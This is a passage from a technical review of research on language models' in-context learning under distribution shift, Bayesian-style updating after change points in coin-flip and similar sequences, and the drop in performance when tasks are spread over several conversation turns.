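Naim and colleagues trace part of the problem to the last step before the prediction. Standard transformers normalize the final vector at each position, rescaling it so that its length can't exceed a fixed bound. A decoder then turns this vector into a number, which therefore has a fixed maximum size too. Naim and colleagues prove this and conclude that no such transformer can follow a non-constant polynomial over all inputs, since the polynomial eventually exceeds the maximum. In their experiments, predictions flattened out at constant levels as the query moved away from the training range. Normalization inside the network doesn't impose this cap, because each layer adds its result to an unnormalized running total.

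To test whether the cap causes the errors, they retrained the network without the final normalization, which removed the limit on its output. It was just as accurate on familiar prompts but did about as badly on large coefficients. They also multiplied all the outputs in a familiar prompt by the same factor. A correct rule would multiply its prediction by that factor too, but the network's predictions grew more slowly, with or without the final normalization. So the normalization does cap the output, but the network isn't computing a correct answer that the cap then cuts off.

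The other proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few examples. If one position's score exceeds all the others by Δ, softmax gives each of the others at most e^(−Δ) times the leader's weight. With 80 positions, a lead of 3 guarantees the leader about a fifth of the total weight, and a lead of 8 guarantees it 97%. Naim and colleagues measure the spread of attention as

effective context size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights),

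which equals the number of positions if all weights are equal and 1 if a single position has all the weight. They kept the examples within the training range and moved only the query. When the queries ranged from −9 to 9, the average effective size in the first layer fell to about 1.8, although the prompt still contained all its examples.

A related calculation suggests why the predictions settle at fixed levels. For a single attention layer and a very large query x, the output is approximately x times a vector that depends on the network's weights and the length of the prompt. The values of the examples affect only a remainder that doesn't grow with x. If normalization then removes the output's overall size, the examples have almost no effect on the result.

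One attempt to undo the concentration was to divide all attention scores by a constant before the softmax, which evens out the weights. This did not fix a trained network, and strong smoothing made it worse. Networks trained from the start with smoothed attention, or with other attention formulas, failed in much the same way. The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines for several variants. For comparison, the last row shows the expected error of always predicting 0.

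| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Retrained with smoothed attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Averaging network without attention | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
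| Always predicting 0 | 0.44 | 4.00 | 11.11 | 44.44 |

Naim and colleagues measured the concentration of attention with distant queries, but they tested smoothing it only with large coefficients, where the query stayed in its familiar range. Smoothing might still help with distant queries.

The averaging network, whose design is close to that of the simpler network in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's comparison, did worse than the transformers on every coefficient range wider than the training range. It has neither attention nor a final normalization, so the failure on large coefficients can occur without either of the proposed causes. Perhaps the explanation is less specific to transformers, and training on small coefficients doesn't force a flexible network to learn how its predictions should grow with the outputs.

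In the only variant that stayed accurate, the transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into a list of features. A fixed ridge-regression formula then fits the outputs to these features, so if the outputs in the prompt are ten times as large, the prediction is too. The error at σ = 10 is roughly 100 times the error at σ = 1, which is the increase expected from the larger scale alone. Naim and colleagues point out that in many applications nobody knows the right fitting method in advance. They report this variant's results only for larger coefficients, not for unfamiliar inputs.

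### When more examples make prediction worse

In all these tests, the examples and the query follow the same rule. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, by Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, studies a concept shift between the examples and the query. Every example follows a vector w, but the right answer to the query follows a different vector, w′. A translation prompt would be like this if all its examples were translated into French but the right answer were in Spanish, and nothing in the prompt indicated the change.

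They analyse ridge regression, for which two extreme cases are easy to work out. Suppose that the inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. With no examples, ridge regression predicts 0, and its expected squared error is the squared length of w′. With unlimited examples it learns w exactly, and the error is the squared length of w′ − w. Let κ be the length of w′ divided by the length of w, and let θ be the angle between the two vectors. As multiples of the squared length of w, the errors are

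no examples: κ²

unlimited examples: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

The examples therefore help only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. If it is smaller, the best number of examples is zero. When the vectors have equal length, the examples help only if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. At equal length, unlimited examples reduce the error from 1 to 0.4 when cos θ is 0.8, but raise it from 1 to 1.4 when cos θ is 0.3. If w′ points the same way as w, the examples increase the error when w′ is less than half as long as w.

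If the ridge penalty is the best one for data without a shift, the error either only rises or only falls as examples accumulate, so comparing the extremes is enough. The proof covers the limit in which the numbers of examples and input dimensions grow together. The amount of noise affects how fast the error changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the error can switch between falling and rising as examples are added, because ridge regression learns the effects of high-variance directions first. When the rule changes only in the low-variance directions, the error falls with the first few examples but can rise with many more. It can rise first and fall later when the rule changes only in the high-variance directions.

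Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on an eight-layer transformer they had trained on about a million linear functions of 32 variables. Its error closely followed the predicted curves, including the reversal under a strong shift. The network learned the rule in the examples well, but that rule was wrong for the query. A model has a better chance when the rule changes partway through the prompt, because the later examples can reveal the new rule.

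In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) study a more favourable case, where the examples and the query share a task that differs from the pretraining data. For a one-layer transformer, they show that suitable examples move the output distribution towards the query's task. They also relate accuracy to context length and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pretraining and query distributions. So an unfamiliar task doesn't by itself make examples harmful. The harm in the ridge analysis comes from the mismatch between the examples and the query.

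### A guarantee within a bounded distance

In apparent contrast to the failures on polynomials, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can be robust to distribution shift if it is large enough and has enough training data. The shift must stay within a fixed distance, which they measure by the chi-squared divergence. To compute it, one divides each task's probability in the test by its probability in training, averages the square of this ratio over the training tasks, and subtracts 1.

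If a test uses only 1% of the training tasks, in their original proportions, the ratio is 100 for those tasks and 0 for the rest. The average squared ratio is then 100, and the divergence is 99. If the test includes tasks that training could never have produced, the divergence is infinite.

In the main theorem, the training tasks are functions of several degrees of smoothness, observed with noise, and the test uses functions of one smoothness s. With n examples and d-dimensional inputs, the expected squared error, not counting the noise in the answer itself, is at most

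C × n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where C depends neither on n nor on the permitted distance. For one-dimensional inputs, ten times as many examples divide this bound by about 4.6 if s = 1 and by about 7.7 if s = 4. The same network therefore learns smoother functions faster, without being told how smooth they are. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate, even one designed for the test distribution, as long as no task is more than a fixed number of times likelier in the test than in training.

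The proof compares the transformer with the ideal Bayesian predictor for the training mixture. This predictor already reaches the right rate on every function that training could have produced. What remains is the transformer's departure from the ideal, which adds at most

4R × √((D + 1) × E)

to the error. Here R is the largest value that any of the functions can take, D is the divergence, and E is the transformer's excess loss on the training distribution. In the 1% example, √(D + 1) is 10, so the transformer needs an excess loss 100 times smaller to get the same guarantee as without a shift. A larger network and more training data can make E as small as necessary, but only after someone has fixed the distance. For any one trained network, the guarantee weakens as the test moves further away.

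The failures described earlier do not contradict this theorem. When Naim and colleagues set σ to 2, three quarters of the straight lines had at least one coefficient that could not occur in training, and at σ = 10 the share was 99%, so the divergence is infinite in both cases. The theorem also assumes that the inputs keep their training distribution, which excludes scaled or shifted inputs. It further assumes that the examples and the query follow the same rule, which excludes the concept shift in the ridge analysis.

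The output cap shows the difference. Ma and colleagues limit the transformer's predictions to between −R and R. This does no harm in their setting, because no permitted test function goes beyond those values, but it guarantees failure on an unbounded polynomial.

A finite divergence isn't enough for a useful guarantee either. In Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's mild shift, every test input could occur in training, but the chi-squared divergence between the training and test distributions of a single input is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The same kind of bound, applied to inputs, would be useful only if the excess training loss were impossibly small.

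Ma and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on about 115 million prompts, each with 30 examples. In training, the random coefficients that define the functions ranged from −1 to 1. When they restricted some of these coefficients to between 0 and 1 in testing, the error stayed close to what it was without the shift. This agrees with the theorem, but it is an easy test because every test function could also have occurred in training.

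### From regression to language models

Not all of the regression results apply to language models. A regression network outputs its answer as a single number, so a bound on the final vector also bounds the answer. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, so the same bound limits how extreme those probabilities can be. It doesn't limit how large a number the model can write, because the model can write the number digit by digit. The results apply more directly to the small transformers that people now use to fill in tables of data from examples in the prompt. Naim and colleagues advise caution with these transformers when the data may shift.

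It is also hard to know whether a prompt lies outside a language model's training distribution. Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT the prompt *Cat → 10, Fish → 25, Bird → ?*, and it replied that two pairs were not enough to determine the answer. After they added *Deer → 17* and *Dog → 13*, ChatGPT identified the rule as multiplying the number of letters by the first letter's position in the alphabet and adding 1, and correctly answered 9 for *Bird*. This exact rule is probably rare in training text, but counting letters and numbering the alphabet are not. A single demonstration like this can't show whether the model learned something new or combined familiar operations.

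The cause is similarly unclear when more examples make a language model perform worse. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which adding examples to the prompt usually helped but lowered performance on some tasks, including the mathematics benchmark MATH. Such a decline could come from a mismatch between the examples and the query or from the unfamiliar length of the prompt.

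## From 2025: how language models weigh old evidence after a change

When the rule changes partway through a prompt, a good predictor has to stop relying on examples that were correct when they appeared. Coin flips are the simplest example, because Bayesian updating for a coin is mostly counting. The predictor keeps two numbers, α for heads and β for tails, and adds 1 to α after each head and to β after each tail. Its probability of heads is α / (α + β). Starting both numbers at 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. After two heads and a tail, the probability of heads is then 3/5.

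If the coin might change, old flips should count for less. The simplest way to arrange this is to multiply both numbers by a forgetting factor λ before adding the new flip:

α ← λα + (1 if heads, 0 if tails)

β ← λβ + (1 if tails, 0 if heads)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary counting. With λ = 0.9, a flip ten steps back has about 35% of the newest flip's weight, and α + β levels off at 1/(1 − λ) = 10, however long the sequence is.

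### Fifty flips or seven

Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads for 50 flips and a 10% chance after that, and that the results match these proportions exactly. Without forgetting, the predictor has α = 46 and β = 6 when the change comes. Each new flip adds an average of 0.1 to α and 0.9 to β, which narrows the gap of 40 by 0.8. α and β are therefore equal after 50 new flips, and the predictor starts to favour tails only after that.

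With λ = 0.9, α is about 9 and β about 1 at the change. After seven new flips, the predicted probability of heads has fallen to 0.48, compared with 0.79 for the predictor that forgets nothing. When a coin's odds are reversed after a long run, the prediction switches sides once the old evidence has lost half its weight. This takes seven flips because 0.9⁷ is just under ½. The length of the old run hardly matters. Without forgetting, 500 old flips would take 500 new ones to cancel.

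Forgetting makes the estimate less accurate if nothing changes. With λ = 0.9 and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the estimate keeps varying around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is as noisy as a plain average of 19 flips. Without forgetting (λ = 1), the standard deviation falls to 0.013 after 500 flips. On a fair coin, the expected loss per flip stays about 0.03 nats above the minimum with λ = 0.9, but is only 0.001 nats above it after 500 flips with λ = 1.

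The best λ therefore depends on how often the source changes, and a prompt rarely includes that information. Researchers can build forgetting into a network's architecture or replace forgetting with explicit inference about change points, but an ordinary language model can use only what it learned in training.

### Fitted values for small models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured which λ best describes such models. Their prompts listed 100 coin flips in words ("I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails"). The chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. After each flip, they recorded the model's probabilities for the next flip, then searched for the λ whose predictions best matched them. All the models in the table are small and have open weights. The last two columns are calculated from λ.

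| Model | Fitted λ | Total weight, in flips | New flips before tails is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as "a slight discount factor". That fits the top of the table but hardly fits the bottom, where the newest flip has about two thirds of the weight and the prediction roughly repeats it. They also observe that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, generally forget faster. This is true of Llama and Gemma, but the instruction-tuned Mistral model forgets more slowly than its base version.

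The paper's main conclusion is that the models update in a roughly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from bad priors. Every model did favour heads before seeing any flips, and models without instruction tuning kept heads at about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Listing as few as three flips in the prompt helped more than stating the rate. But a bad prior can't explain much of the error late in a sequence, because the models discount the prior along with old flips. With λ = 0.88, the prior keeps less than 1% of its original weight after 40 flips. If the coin's bias is constant, a λ well below 1 is itself an updating error.

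### Forgetting or noticing

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to a six-sided die and to numbers from a normal distribution. Each sequence had 100 observations. At the 51st, the die began to favour another face, or the mean of the numbers dropped from 2 to −2. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning. The fitted λ was below 1 for every model on both tasks.

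The distance between a model's predictions and those of its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are proficient at discounted updating. The percentage understates how far the models depart from the filter, because the total also includes the distance between the fitted filter and the true odds, which is unavoidably large just after the change.

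The larger problem is that one change and one fitted number can't show how a model adapts. A predictor that keeps every count until the data look wrong, then discards them all and starts again, would also move to the new face within a few rolls. A filter with λ = 1 would describe this predictor badly after the change, so the fitted λ would be below 1 even though the predictor had discarded nothing before the change.

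Zhang and colleagues also sorted one model's hidden states (the vectors inside the network) into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the observations before and after the change almost perfectly. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because a filter that forgets at a steady rate also spends most of the sequence near one of two predictions.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then switched the mean to 700. An observer who assumes the source never changes would still expect a mean of about 392 after 300 new numbers. The model's predictions moved to 700 far sooner. Their spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, which Sarfati and colleagues interpret as uncertainty about the source. But steady forgetting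 would also widen the spread, because for a while the remembered numbers come from both sources. Repeated changes are more informative than a single switch, because a filter with a fixed λ reacts the same way every time.

They also found that when the source alternated between the two means every thousand numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches than at early ones. A fixed λ can't produce this result. The model seems to have learned from the prompt that this source switches. They present this as early evidence, and it comes from a single model with about a billion parameters.

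### What an old flip is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, provide data for a sharper test, although they collected it for another purpose. They show a model n flips, add m new flips of the same coin, and measure how much the old and new flips each affect the prediction. The ratio tells how many new flips the old ones are worth. Without forgetting, 64 old flips are worth 64 new ones. Under steady forgetting, their worth is

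m × λᵐ × (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λᵐ),

which is only 3.6 for λ = 0.9, n = 64 and m = 16. Two predictions follow for any λ below 1. The worth of the old flips should level off as n grows, because the earliest ones fade away. It should also fall as m grows, because more new flips push the old ones further back.

The smaller models partly fit the predictions. When Li and colleagues measured the probability of heads as the next outcome, a record of old flips was worth 3 to 7 flips in Qwen3-8B whatever its length, about what λ = 0.9 would give. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value hardly grew beyond 32 old flips and reached 17 for a record of 64. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, contradict both predictions. Its records were worth about a third of their length at every length, with no sign of levelling off at 64. As the number of new flips rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the worth of 64 old flips rose from 15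 to 21 to 27. Under a filter with a λ of about 0.97, chosen to match the middle value, it would have fallen from 24 to 16.

Layout matters as much as distance. In one comparison, the sixteen new flips followed a record of 64, either on a labelled line of their own or as a continuation of the record's line. Raising the share of heads among the new flips from 25% to 75% should raise the prediction by 10 percentage points. On their own line, the new flips raised it by 18 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 36 in Qwen3-8B and 38 in Qwen3.8-27B. On the record's line, the same flips raised it by 0, 4 and 9 points. No single λ can describe these models, because they react to the new flips more than they should in one layout and less than they should in the other.

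The format around the flips also matters. In a bare stream of 0s and 1s, the three smallest models also responded to new flips on the same line. With the prose format of Gupta and colleagues and a change after flip 50, these models depended heavily on the later half. They scored 0.85, 1.02 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 means that both halves count equally and 1 means that only the last fifty flips count. Strong recency after a change is therefore repeatable, but a fitted λ depends on the format as well as the model.

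### The disputed role of attention

Zhang and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether attention weights reflect forgetting. In their introduction, they describe the quality of the updates as "decoupled from the raw magnitude of attention scores". In their results section, however, they call attention a primary modulator of the model's accuracy and report that, for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, attention to past observations had a correlation of −0.85 with the distance from the fitted filter.

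Even the strong correlation is hard to interpret, because attention to the past and the stability of an estimate can both change as a sequence gets longer, which would make them correlate even if neither caused the other. In a related set-up, where the middle flips came from one coin and the outer flips from another, Gupta and colleagues found correlations of 0.02 and −0.03 between attention and the quality of the estimate.

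Li and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than either correlation. They blocked Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the start of a 64-flip record once the record had ended. Blocking the first 16 flips did not change the record's worth, but blocking the first 48 cut it to 29% of its original value. The model had processed the later flips while it could still attend to the earlier ones, so it could have carried a running count forward. Instead, it apparently went back to the flips themselves for each prediction. A model may need access to old evidence even if the amount of attention it gives that evidence doesn't indicate how well it uses it.

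### A consistency test from 2024

Before either filter study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the Bayesian account in a different way. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips. It can predict the next flip directly, or it can first generate 24 more flips and then predict the one after those. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so if the model is Bayesian, the second prediction, averaged over many generated sequences, must equal the first. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

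Counting passes the test. After two heads in three flips, the probability of heads is 0.6. An invented head would raise it to 4/6, and an invented tail would lower it to 3/6. The invented flip is heads with probability 0.6, so the average is still 0.6.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 flips, results fell outside that range more often. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test, even with short continuations. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

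The test can't detect forgetting, however, because the forgetting rule used for coins also passes it. With α = 8, β = 2 and λ = 0.9, the probability of heads is 0.8. An invented head moves it to 0.82 and an invented tail moves it to 0.72, so the average is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.8. Forgetting does change how far the invented continuations spread apart. For a Bayesian predictor of a fixed coin, that spread shrinks steadily as real flips accumulate, while one that forgets stays uncertain. Falck and colleagues also measured this uncertainty and found that it shrank more slowly than it should have in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which forgetting would explain, as would other faults.

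The test assumes exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models respond to order even then, but object to treating this as a yes-or-no refutation. They measure the extra log loss that the order effect causes, and trace the effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position. The models' predictions were still closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies, especially when there was little data. A model that ignored order would pass the test, but it could not avoid the 50-flip delay after a change.

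### A hundred turns with a constant coin

All these prompts presented their evidence as a single block of text. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, spread it over a conversation. The user reports one coin flip per turn, and the assistant replies only "Noted". At intervals, over up to 100 flips, the model predicts the next one. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions were often too extreme, near 0% or 100% for coins whose true rates were 25% and 75%.

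This is weak evidence about forgetting, because the coin never changes and each question repeats the total numbers of heads and tails, so a model could ignore the individual flips. It is also unclear how much of the excess confidence is about the coin. The models had to predict the next flip by choosing one of two letters, and for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, heads is always the best choice. A model may therefore give the letter for heads a probability of 99% because it is the best answer, not because it estimates a 99% chance of heads. Li and colleagues observed something like this in Qwen3-8B. When they told it to assume a particular rate of heads, it reported the rate correctly, but its one-letter prediction swung from almost certain tails to almost certain heads as the rate increased.

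The error also depended on how the flips were grouped into messages. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters was off by 0.26 on average when it received one flip per turn, 0.15 with ten per turn, and 0.18 with all the flips in one message. The gap between formats was smaller in larger models.

In another BayesBench task, the model that was better at identifying the source of its data was worse at predicting from it. The models read 50 film ratings by one user, decided which of four taste profiles the user had, and predicted a rating for a new film. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the Bayesian answer and 1 is the worst possible, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.45 on identifying the profile, against 0.61 for the 3-billion one, but 0.53 on predicting the rating, against 0.28. The comparison with the Bayesian answer is a little unfair to both models, because the prompt gave only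 average ratings for each profile and the Bayesian reference used the full distributions.

Conversation can also bias a model's initial judgment. In a task based on Reddit posts about personal conflicts, models that talked with a simulated poster were less inclined to find the poster at fault than models that only read the same facts. The bias was strongest early, before the most relevant facts had appeared. Larger models became less biased as the facts came in, while smaller ones tended to stay biased.

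Reacting strongly to evidence does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models revised their belief in a scientific hypothesis as up to 16 pieces of evidence appeared. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 2.7 on average. Claude Opus 5 moved least, by a factor of about 1.4. Yet Qwen3 also had the worst Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities.

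### Late 2026: larger models and written counts

Li and colleagues also asked for estimates in words, either of the next flip or of the number of heads in the next hundred, so that they could include models whose internal probabilities they couldn't read. They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters this way. The prompt said that the new flips came from the same coin, so 64 old flips should again have been worth 64 new ones, but they were worth between 20 and 53. When the prompt gave only the totals instead of the individual flips, the value ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

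Reasoning before the answer largely removed the error. Three of the Qwen models then wrote down the old totals, added the new flips and answered from the sum, and 64 old flips had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. The answer followed the written total even when the model had miscounted. This fits the idea that these models keep no internal count and depend on text they can reread, so writing the count down lets them use it.

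Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64. Claude used a reasoning step that can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. The coin stayed the same in these tests, so keeping all the evidence was correct. The results don't show how quickly these models would discard old evidence after an unannounced change. A model that adds up totals faithfully could be slow to do so. If it pooled all the flips, it would behave like the predictor with λ = 1 and need 50 new flips in the opening example.

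The difference in how models weigh a full record and its totals matters in practice because many systems shorten a long conversation by replacing old turns with a summary. A summary can leave the current answer unchanged but alter how easily the next few turns will overturn it. There is no simple correction, because the effect differs in direction between models. When the question was about the next hundred flips, a summary carried four to five times as much weight as the full record in Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3-32B, but less than half as much in Qwen3.5-397B.

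## May 2025: models do worse when a task is spread over several turns

People often start with a vague request to a chatbot and add the details as they go. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce tested language models on such conversations and released a preprint in May 2025. The final version is Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either complete in one message or piece by piece over several turns. Scores were on average 39% lower when the task came in pieces.

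### Cutting up an instruction

One of the tasks is a school word problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues split the problem into short messages that they call shards. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. How long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight?
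2. He is fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He needs 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always states the goal. Each later shard adds one piece of information, and these later shards must make sense in any order. In the order above, a model can give a plausible answer of three hours after the fourth shard, but the fifth shard makes that answer wrong.

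A language model drafted the shards. An automatic check then ran each instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with the shards shuffled in one message. An instruction passed only if both versions with shards scored at least 80% of the original. Every remaining instruction was then reviewed and edited by hand, and the final set had 627.

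### The simulated user

In a sharded conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, chooses the shard that fits best, and rephrases it casually. It can reveal at most one shard per turn. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, the user can answer with that shard. If the model asks something the shards don't cover, the user may reply "I don't know". Nobody tells the tested model that the task will arrive in pieces.

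GPT-4o-mini also sorts the replies into seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or a complete answer, and only complete answers are scored. The conversation ends when an answer is right or no shards are left, and the best answer counts. This scoring favours the sharded version, because a model has several chances in conversation but only one when it gets the whole task at once.

Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found that the simulator's mistakes disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them, far too few to explain the drop.

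### Six tasks and 200,000 conversations

The models had to write Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solve maths problems, write captions for tables, and summarise about twenty documents with citations. The first four tasks have right and wrong answers. The caption score measures overlap with captions written by people, and another language model judges the summaries on coverage and citations.

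The 15 models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each of three formats, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows the models' average score out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
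| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores fell from the first column to the last in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, and rose by 0.2 points in the other (two models couldn't fit the summary task into their context). The relative drop was no smaller for stronger models. GPT-4.1 lost 38% of its score and Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.5%.

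The 39% is a relative figure, based on dividing the score over several turns by the score on the original instruction for each model and task, and averaging these ratios. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but this doesn't match the detailed results, where the average score falls from about 66 to 39 with the six tasks weighted equally.

### What the single-message control rules out

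Splitting an instruction changes its wording and might lose information. The middle column of the table shows a test of this, in which the model gets the same shards as a bulleted list in a single message. Scores in this format averaged about 95% of those on the original instructions, so new wording and lost information can explain only a small part of the drop. The rewording lowered smaller models' scores more, to 86–92% of the original.

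The good result is partly due to selection, because instructions that did badly in this format had already been removed. This doesn't weaken the control, which is meant to ensure that the shards contain what a model needs.

Prompt length probably isn't the explanation either. Most conversations were under 8,000 tokens and none reached 20,000, which is short for these models.

But the control doesn't separate several possible causes. In a sharded conversation, the facts arrive late and are scattered among other text, much of which the model wrote. The comparison with a single message changes all of these conditions at once.

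### Aptitude and unreliability

A model can lose points because it can no longer solve a task at all, or because it solves the task on some runs and not on others. Laban and colleagues use the ten runs of each instruction to tell these apart:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Both are averages over all instructions.

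Suppose a model always solves nine out of ten instructions and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. In conversation, its average drops to 60. If it now always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine on six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability has risen to 90.

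The results were closer to the second case. Average aptitude fell by about 15%, from 76 with the original instructions to 65 in the sharded conversations, while unreliability rose by 112%, from 24 to 50. When the whole instruction came in one message, the better models were also more reliable, with an unreliability of 14 for GPT-4.1 and 49 for Llama-3.1-8B. In conversation, the gap was much smaller, with 47 for GPT-4.1 and 56 for Llama.

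Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures, however, when answers are simply right or wrong. Any instruction that a model solves two to eight times out of ten scores 100 on both. If a model's success rate falls from ten in ten to two in ten, its aptitude doesn't change, and the whole loss appears as unreliability. The small drop in aptitude therefore means only that most tasks remain solvable on a lucky run, whereas a user who has the conversation once can expect the average result.

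### Two turns, longer reasoning and lower temperature

To test whether the number of turns matters, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each, merged the shards into anything from one to eight messages, and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two messages were enough to cause most of the increase in unreliability, which rose for GPT-4o from 19 with one message to 49 with two. They conclude that the number of messages hardly matters once there is more than one. That fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability was 45 with two messages and between 53 and 65 with more. But GPT-4o's unreliability rose further, to 71 with eight messages, so the number of messages did make some difference.

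Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did no better. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models. The paper suggests that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements.

They also added one sentence telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them. Its average score on the four tasks with right or wrong answers rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

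Another experiment lowered the temperature (τ), which makes the choice of each token less random. When the whole instruction came in one message, setting τ to 0 instead of 1 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3. In sharded conversations, setting τ to 0 for both the model and the simulated user only cut unreliability from 41 to about 30 for GPT-4o and from 50 to about 30 for GPT-4o-mini. Real users have no temperature setting to lower. Some randomness remains at τ = 0 because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. These rarely matter in a single reply, but in a conversation one changed word can lead the model to ask a different question and the user to reveal a different shard, which changes later turns too.

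### Saying it all again

Repeating the facts should help if the problem is that they are scattered. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the same four tasks. In a recap, the user sends one more message at the end, saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing all the shards again. In what they call a snowball conversation, the user repeats the earlier shards in every message before adding a new one.

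| Model | Original instruction | Shards in one message | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. It isn't very practical, because during a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. The snowball method doesn't have this problem, but it recovered only 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. (Later work also tests reminders as a way to limit drift in dialogue.)

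The earlier conversation seems to do harm even after the user has repeated every fact. GPT-4o failed in 41% of the sharded conversations, and the recap rescued about 43% of those. The recap's last message contains everything in the single-message version, but when GPT-4o gets all the shards in one message with nothing before it, it fails only 9% of the time. Even if it had also failed all of those instructions in conversation, a fresh start would have rescued 78% of the failed cases. The remark about wrong answers may also contribute to this difference.

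This supports the paper's advice to users. When a conversation goes wrong, they can ask the model to collect all the requirements so far, then paste the result into a new chat.

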